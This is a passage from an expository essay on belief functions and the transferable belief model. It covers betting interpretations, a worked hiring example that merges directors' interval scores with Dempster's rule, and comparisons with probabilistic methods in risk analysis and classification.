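Under these terms, using your beliefs as prices doesn't expose you to a Dutch book. Suppose you sell $1 tickets on scores 2 and 3 for nothing and buy a $1 ticket on the pair for $1. With ordinary tickets you would lose $1, but here you owe nothing on the single scores, collect $1 on the pair and break even. This works in general because the masses now serve as ordinary probabilities for what the parties will learn, and the belief in a set is the probability that they will learn enough to be sure the score is in it.

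Some prices still lead to a loss. If you price score 2 at 30 cents, score 3 at 30 cents and the pair at 50, a bookmaker sells you the two single tickets and buys a ticket on the pair from you. You pay 60 cents and receive 50, and you never collect more on the single tickets than you owe on the pair ticket, so you lose at least 10 cents. Jaffray showed that prices avoid every such loss exactly when they form a belief function. *Coherence in the aggregate* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2015) proposes a betting method for belief functions on events that can be true to a degree, such as "the candidate is good".

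These are bets on what will be revealed, and a Bayesian can accept them without conceding anything. The price also depends on when the parties settle. In the examiner example, if they settle when they know only the coin's result, a ticket on score 2 is worth nothing. If they wait until someone has also reported whether the score is a 3, the ticket pays whenever examiner B gave a 2, and the masses don't determine how likely that is.

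Kerkvliet and Meester, in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017), keep the ordinary ticket but read its price as Walley read lowest probabilities, as the most a person will pay with no obligation to sell. Many lowest probabilities aren't belief functions, so they need a stricter requirement. In *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015), they allow for cases where a person knows only that the answer lies in a certain set, and prove that a requirement of this kind yields exactly the belief functions.

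An example shows what this excludes. Suppose again that you know only that none of three scores has a probability above 1/2. The lowest probability is then 1/2 for each pair and 0 for each single score, so Walley would let you pay $1.50 in all for $1 tickets on the three pairs. You would pay $1 in all for a second collection, made up of a $1 ticket on the whole list and one on each single score. If you learn the exact score, both collections guarantee $2. If you learn only a pair that contains it, both guarantee $1. If you learn nothing, the pair tickets guarantee nothing and the second collection guarantees $1. You would therefore pay more for the pair tickets even though they never guarantee more than the second collection.

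If your prices bind you only as a buyer, the $3 book over time can't start, because your belief in score 3 is 0 and you won't pay $4 for the ticket on it. But you will still pay $12 for the $24 ticket on score 1 and sell it for $12 if you learn the score isn't 3, so you break even if it isn't 3 and lose $12 if it is. The three prisoners book still works in full, because the belief that prisoner a will die equals its plausibility both before and after the answer, so there is no gap between your buying and selling prices. The fault there is in Dempster's conditioning. Kerkvliet and Meester avoid Dempster's rule of combination, which they say their theory doesn't need.

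Glenn Shafer also gave up the idea that degrees of belief are prices a person offers. In *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (2010), he proposed a reading named after the mathematician Jean Ville, in which adopting a set of odds means judging that no strategy for betting at those odds will multiply the money it risks by a large factor. Shafer argued that both the price reading and Ville's fit ordinary probabilities and justify Bayesian conditioning, but that only Ville's fits belief functions and justifies Dempster's rule. Using the rule also requires judging that the new information wouldn't help anyone beat the original odds.

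The examiner example fails this test if the same situation occurs often enough. Suppose again that each examiner marks 50 of 100 candidates and B gives 20 of them a 3. Whenever the source says "not 3", someone bets a tenth of their money on A at even odds. They win 50 of those 80 bets and lose 30, which multiplies their money by about 5. After 800 bets with the same proportion of wins, their money has multiplied by about nine million. The news was therefore relevant to the coin. You could also have known which way to bet, because B can only make "not 3" less likely than A does.

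The coded note from Laskey's discussion is a different case. A fair coin chose between two codes, and the note means "1" in one and "2 or 3" in the other. After you learn that the score isn't 3, the odds on the coin depend on whether 1s or 2s are more common among candidates. If you have no idea which are, you don't know which side of the coin to bet on, so it is easier to accept the judgement that the news is irrelevant to the coin.

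### Equal prices without equal beliefs

Dubois, Prade and Smets pointed out that equal betting prices don't imply equal beliefs. Someone may price scores 2 and 3 at 50 cents each because a fair coin chose between them, or because they know nothing about which is right. The examiner example has the same ambiguity. All three people in this table start with prices of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for scores 1, 2 and 3.

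| Masses | Belief in score 1 | Price of score 1 after "not 3" | Certain loss per $1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 on {1}, 1/4 on {2}, 1/4 on {3} | 1/2 | 2/3 | none |
| 1/2 on {1}, 1/2 on {2, 3} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 1/4 on {1}, 3/4 on {1, 2, 3} | 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/32 |

When only a person's prices are known, Dubois, Prade and Smets proposed assuming the least committed beliefs that would produce those prices. Here, those beliefs are the masses in the bottom row. If the prices are 50 cents each on scores 2 and 3, the pair gets a mass of 1, so the person has no belief in either score alone.

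Asking for a price with a refund won't tell the three people apart, because they would all pay 2/3 for a ticket on score 1 that is refunded if the score is 3. Splitting score 2 into "2 minus" and "2 plus" on the list will tell them apart, because the price of a 2 is then 1/4 for the person in the top row, 1/3 for the one in the middle and 3/8 for the one at the bottom. Asking again after the news will also tell them apart. But as long as they both buy and sell at pignistic prices, a bookmaker can exploit any change that sets the lower two apart from the Bayesian in the top row.

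## Several interval scores for one candidate

A company rarely judges a candidate on one vague answer. In the hiring problem of Dubois and colleagues, the directors gave 15 answers, six of which were intervals. To combine the answers, the company has to decide how much to trust each director and how much each criterion matters. These decisions can change the result more than the choice between equal probabilities and undivided masses.

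### Two directors on learning capacity

The marketing director scored the candidate's learning capacity "2 to 3", and the human resources director scored it "2 to 4". Dubois and colleagues did not completely trust either score and adjusted both before merging them.

The first step is to allow for an error of one point. The possibility is 1 that a director's answer contains the true score, 0.5 that it misses by one point, and 0 that it misses by more. The answer "2 to 3" then leaves scores 2 and 3 fully plausible, 1 and 4 half plausible, and 5 excluded. The corresponding masses are 1/2 on {2, 3} and 1/2 on {1, 2, 3, 4}. For the answer "2 to 4", they are 1/2 on {2, 3, 4} and 1/2 on the whole scale.

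Next they discounted each answer, keeping part of its mass and moving the rest to the whole scale. The part they kept was

0.95 × (self-confidence / 3) × (0.75 + 0.25 × (trust − 1) / 3).

Self-confidence is the director's rating of their own competence on the criterion, from 0 to 3. Trust is the company's rating of the director, from 1 to 3. The marketing director has a self-confidence of 2 and a trust of 3, and keeps 0.581 of the mass. The human resources director has a self-confidence of 3 and a trust of 2, and keeps 0.792.

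| Set of scores | Marketing | Human resources | Combined by Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} | 0.290 | 0 | 0.290 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 0 | 0.396 | 0.281 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.290 | 0 | 0.175 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 0.419 | 0.604 | 0.253 |

All of the 0.290 on {2, 3} stays there because both of the other director's sets contain {2, 3}. Scores 2 and 3 each have a pignistic probability of 0.290/2 + 0.281/3 + 0.175/4 + 0.253/5, or about 0.33.

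Dubois and colleagues criticized the equal-probability analysis but didn't run it. Its nearest equivalent is to divide each director's masses equally among the scores first, then multiply the two distributions and rescale. The next table compares dividing before combining with dividing after, and adds Cobb and Shenoy's plausibility transformation and the result with no adjustments.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
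|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine masses, then divide (TBM) | 0.095 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.188 | 0.051 |
| Divide each answer, then multiply | 0.086 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.179 | 0.046 |
| Plausibility transformation | 0.126 | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.209 | 0.075 |
| TBM or equal shares, answers taken as certain | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the masses early instead of late changes the probability of a 2 by about 0.01, while the allowance for errors and the discounts change it by 0.17.

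The production director's "4", with a self-confidence of 2 and a trust of 1, keeps 0.475 of its mass. Adding this opinion makes 4 the most likely score, with a probability of 0.37 in the TBM and 0.39 if one divides each mass equally among the scores it covers before combining. The finance director's "1 to 5" changes nothing in either calculation.

### The candidate as a whole

Dubois and colleagues then converted the score on each criterion into an overall goodness score from 1 to 5, using a table that is more lenient on less important criteria. Communication and creativity matter most, and their scores stay the same. On analysis and decision-making, a 4 counts as a 5. On learning and experience, which matter least, a 2 counts as a 3, a 3 as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. They then combined the six criteria with Dempster's rule.

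The result was a mass of 0.34 on goodness 4, 0.58 on goodness 5 and 0.08 on the pair. The betting probabilities are 0.38 for goodness 4 and 0.62 for goodness 5, and the expected goodness is 4.61. Dubois and colleagues concluded that there was strong support for the candidate being good.

Applying the goodness table literally doesn't give these figures. No score on analysis translates into a goodness of exactly 4, so Dempster's rule would leave no mass on 4. Filling the gaps, so that "3 or 5" becomes "3, 4 or 5", reproduces the published probabilities to within about 0.01.

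The same calculation shows a larger problem. Only about 1.4% of the total mass is free of contradiction, and the published probabilities come from rescaling that 1.4% to 1. Much of the conflict comes from creativity, which the marketing director scored 5 and the human resources director scored 1. Even after the discounts, 69% of the mass on that criterion ends up on the empty set.

The rest comes mainly from using Dempster's rule across criteria. The rule treats all sources as evidence about the same fact. A 4 for communication becomes evidence that the candidate's goodness is 4, and a 5 for creativity becomes evidence that it is 5, so a candidate with uneven talents produces conflicting evidence. Elsewhere, Smets took heavy conflict as a sign that the sources concern different things. In his example, two sensors indicate a fault in one component of a machine and two indicate a fault in another.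 The conflict is 0.90 if only one component has failed and zero if both have. By that reasoning, the six criteria shouldn't be merged as evidence about a single number.

Equal shares have more effect here than they did on learning capacity. Filling the gaps in the same way but dividing each criterion's masses equally before merging the criteria gives goodness 5 a betting probability of 0.78 instead of 0.62. Both methods still favour the candidate.

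The possibility-theory calculation takes the candidate's lowest criterion score as the overall score. Less important criteria have a floor, so learning and experience never count as less than 4, and analysis and decision-making never count as less than 2. Overall scores of 2, 3 and 4 came out as fully possible, 1 as somewhat less possible and 5 as impossible. A 5 is impossible because both directors who assessed communication gave the candidate a 4, so the lowest score can't be higher than 4.

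From the same 15 answers, one method therefore makes 5 the most likely overall score and the other rules it out. Dubois and colleagues traced the difference to how they had aggregated the criteria. Their TBM calculation let strengths compensate for weaknesses, while taking the minimum doesn't. They had also interpreted a "less important" criterion in two ways, as one that is easier to satisfy and as one that is partly satisfied whatever the score. Neither reason involves how one represents a score of "2 or 3".

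### What the TBM calculation added

The 1999 remark about extraneous data is true of one step, since nobody divided the mass on {2, 3} between the two scores until the end. But the directors' ratings were only ordered labels, and the hiring problem contained no number that one could treat as a quantity. Dubois and colleagues supplied the 0.5 for a one-point error, the 0.95 and 0.75 in the discount formula, the equal spacing of the confidence levels and the goodness table. They acknowledged this, calling the allowance for errors only "reasonable" and using the discounts "for the purpose of the example".

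In their defence, a probability analysis would need similar numbers and would also add the equal shares. They also recommended varying the numbers to see whether the conclusion holds. The comparison still favours the TBM less than their remark suggests. A Bayesian can assign, for each true score, a probability that a director answers "2 to 3". These probabilities replace the allowance for errors, the discount and the equal shares. Both the Bayesian and the TBM analyst then have to say how directors err, and most of the added information is in those assumptions.

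Dempster's rule also assumes that the directors formed their opinions separately. If a colleague merely repeats the marketing director's answer and both are counted, the mass left on the whole scale falls from 0.419 to 0.176 with no new evidence. Dubois and colleagues noted that more cautious rules avoid this. Ha-Duong (2008), in *A hierarchical fusion of expert opinion in the TBM*, grouped 16 real experts into schools of thought, applied a cautious rule within each school, and merged the schools with a rule that assumes only that some of them are right.

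### Adding unknown scores

Equal shares cause bigger problems when scores are added. Suppose the scores on two criteria are completely unknown, so each could be any whole number from 1 to 5, and the company wants a total of at least 9. If each score gets independent equal shares, the probability is 3/25, or 0.12, because only (4, 5), (5, 4) and (5, 5) qualify. If the nine possible totals from 2 to 10 get equal shares instead, the probability is 2/9, or about 0.22. With no assumptions about how likely the scores are, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

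The TBM gives a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, which match those bounds. Its price for a bet is 0.12 if the betting frame consists of the pairs and 0.22 if it consists of the totals.

Assuming independence matters as much as assuming equal probabilities. If each score's possible values are equally likely but nothing is known about how the two scores are related, the probability of a total of at least 9 can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. It is 0 if a high score on one criterion always comes with a low score on the other, and 0.4 if a 4 on either criterion always comes with a 5 on the other.

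If all six criteria are unknown, the company can average their scores. One score with equal probabilities has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, while the average of six independent scores has a standard deviation of √(2/6), or about 0.58. The probability that the average is at least 4 is only 5.6%, and so is the probability that it is at most 2. A company that knows nothing about any criterion is therefore 89% sure that the candidate's average lies strictly between 2 and 4.

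A Bayesian can blame the assumption of independence. Good candidates tend to score well on several criteria at once, and someone who believes this won't treat the scores as independent. If we treat every set of frequencies for the five marks as equally likely, the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.78. If the six scores are always identical, it is 1.41, the same as for a single score, and the probability of an average of at least 4 is 0.4. Each of these assumptions adds information that nobody reported.

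Bounds, by contrast, are too wide when errors tend to cancel. If 100 prices are each rounded to the nearest dollar, the bounds allow the total to be off by as much as $50. If we assume that the rounding errors are independent and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere within 50 cents either way, the total has a 95% probability of being off by no more than about $6. Both assumptions are plausible here, because whether one price rounds up or down rarely has anything to do with the next. Relying only on the bounds would discard that useful knowledge.

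### Fifty-five risk analysts

Risk analysts face the same problem when they multiply uncertain quantities. Many use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values for each input and records the results. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) asked an email list of risk analysts about the product AB when A lies between 0.2 and 0.4, B lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known.

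Fifty-five people replied. About two thirds multiplied the end points and answered "0.06 to 0.2". Almost a third favoured a probabilistic approach, usually a simulation with probability spread evenly over each range, and two people spread it evenly over the range of the product.

These answers differ most near the ends. If A and B independently get equal shares, the product has a 2.6% probability of exceeding 0.18. Spreading probability evenly over the product's interval instead gives 14%. Ferson objected that nothing in the question justified concentrating probability in the middle, and that the true value might be at either end.

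In a second problem, A lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and B follows a known lognormal distribution with a median of 5. If every value of A in the interval gets equal probability, the product of A and B is less than 1 about 15% of the time. The true frequency is 50% if A is 0.2 but only about 2% if A is 0.3, so the evidence wouldn't support an analyst who reported 15% to a regulator as a frequency.

Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, drew the general distinction between variability, a real spread of values such as the weights of different people, and ignorance, a lack of knowledge about a value. They wanted analysts to treat the two separately, and warned that the usual way of doing so, a simulation inside a simulation, often requires unjustified assumptions. According to Ferson, they argued that for risk analysis the only reasonable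 answer to the first problem is the range from 0.06 to 0.2.

That conclusion depends on the purpose. Ferson allowed that equal shares may be reasonable for representing a single unknown number, but objected to reading the resulting probabilities as frequencies, such as how often a dose will exceed a limit. For a subjective Bayesian, the 15% is only the analyst's confidence in one case. In the hiring case, Ferson's objection applies to a company that wants to know what share of "2 or 3" candidates are really 3s. A company that must decide on a single candidate is closer to the exception he allowed.

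### The Sandia problems

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, organized a test of the rival methods. Oberkampf, Helton and colleagues (2004), in *Challenge problems*, set out two small systems with all the input numbers and asked specialists to solve them for a workshop in August 2002. One system was the formula y = (a + b)^a. In its simplest version, a lies between 0.1 and 1, b lies between 0 and 1, and nothing more is known. Participants had to state any assumption they added, such as a probability distribution over an interval.

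*Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop*, by Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues, reports that almost everyone who solved this version gave the range from 0.69 to 2. The solvers used belief functions, sets of probabilities and several other theories. Two papers gave 0.79 as the lower limit because their calculations used only the end points of a and b, but the lowest value occurs where b is 0 and a is about 0.37.

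Equal probabilities give a much more definite result. If a and b are independent and uniformly distributed over their ranges, the probability that y exceeds 1.5 is about 8%. If y itself is uniformly distributed over its range, the probability is 38%.

The agreement weakened when several sources gave different ranges for the same quantity, which is the position of the four directors. Two of the approaches gave these limits for the expected value of y:

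| Ranges supplied | Keep only what all sources allow, or join the ranges if they conflict | Average the sources with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Four nested ranges for b | 0.96 to 1.80 | 0.84 to 1.89 |
| Four ranges for b, some incompatible | 0.69 to 2.00 | 0.83 to 1.73 |
| Incompatible ranges for both a and b | 0.69 to 2.00 | 0.95 to 1.25 |

When the ranges are nested, intersecting them gives the narrower answer. Averaging gives the narrower one when they conflict, and in the last row it is less than a quarter as wide. Dempster's rule, applied to the conflicting ranges as if each were certain, gives no answer, because all the mass goes to the empty set. The merging rule therefore mattered more here than whether the result was expressed as masses or sets of probabilities. In versions with only one source for each quantity, Ferson and colleagues also found differences they couldn't explain.

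Several probabilists rejected the exercise. The statistician Tony O'Hagan didn't believe anyone could ever know only that a quantity lies in an interval. He and Jeremy Oakley answered one problem after adding information to it. Roger Cooke, a specialist in expert judgement, called the problems "bizarre" and held that experts' subjective probabilities would be enough for any real problem.

Ferson and colleagues replied with cases in which the observation gives only an interval. For example, an inspector finds a component working on one visit and broken on the next, or a laboratory can say only that a concentration is below its detection limit. These examples don't fully answer O'Hagan, because an engineer usually knows something about how such components age. The reply is stronger when nobody has studied the component and the engineer doesn't know anything more about it.

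NASA later ran a similar exercise, asking for ways to handle sparse data and to combine random variation with lack of knowledge in safety-critical systems (NASA 2014). General Electric and the Southwest Research Institute entered Bayesian solutions (NASA 2017), so probabilists did take part in a test of this kind.

### Classifying cases with vague labels

Smets used classification for a practical comparison where the right answers are known. A computer has to assign a new case to a class, such as a disease, based on earlier cases, some of which have only a vague label such as "A or B". Thierry Denœux invented a method that treats each earlier case as evidence that the new case belongs to one of the classes in the earlier case's label. The method discounts this evidence more the further the earlier case's measurements are from those of the new case. It then combines the evidence with Dempster's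 rule and chooses the class with the highest pignistic probability.

In Smets's account of Y. De Smet's experiments, the rival was linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method that separates classes by straight boundaries. It received the exact labels, while the TBM method received only the vague ones. These are the average percentages of correct answers over five runs:

| Artificial data | TBM, vague labels | Discriminant analysis, exact labels |
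|---|---|---|
| Three classes in a triangle, every label a pair | 92.2 | 93.2 |
| Three classes in a line, the middle one labelled vaguely | 92.6 | 95.4 |
| Five classes, wrong classes added to labels by coin toss | 83.2 | 86.8 |

The TBM method scored 1 to 4 points lower than its rival, which had better information and was the best possible method on these data. Vague labels evidently contain most of the information a classifier needs. They are also common in practice. For example, Smets described a doctor whose old records use two disease categories because medicine had not yet recognized the third.

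The experiments don't compare undivided masses with equal shares, because none of the competing methods used the vague labels. A small example suggests the difference may be slight. Suppose a new case has two neighbours, labelled "A or B" and "A or C", and each keeps 0.6 of its mass. Dempster's rule followed by the pignistic formula gives class A a probability of 0.65. Dividing each neighbour's mass equally and then multiplying gives 0.62. A gets the highest probability either way, because it is the only class on both labels.

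Smets's widest margin, 73% against 51%, came from data with exact labels. The classes differed in how widely their members were scattered, which breaks an assumption of linear discriminant analysis. The result counts in favour of a method that looks at neighbours, but it isn't evidence about how well the method handles ignorance. On real data with exact labels, the TBM method was close to three established methods overall, though it came last on two of the simpler sets, with 93.5% on the diabetes data against 97.3% to 99.1% for the other methods.

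Smets admitted that thorough comparisons were still missing and called for benchmark tests. Other results depend on which probability model the TBM is compared with. Smets (1992) described a reliability problem in which the TBM's answer was "diametrically opposed" to the Bayesian one. According to Smets's own list of publications, his later work with François Delmotte on target identification showed that the TBM took less computation than the classical probability method. Cobb and Shenoy cited that work among studies that made belief functions look better by comparing them with pignistic probabilities. They argued that the advantage disappears in all these examples if the probability model is built from plausibilities instead, because the belief-function and probability models then reach the same qualitative conclusions.
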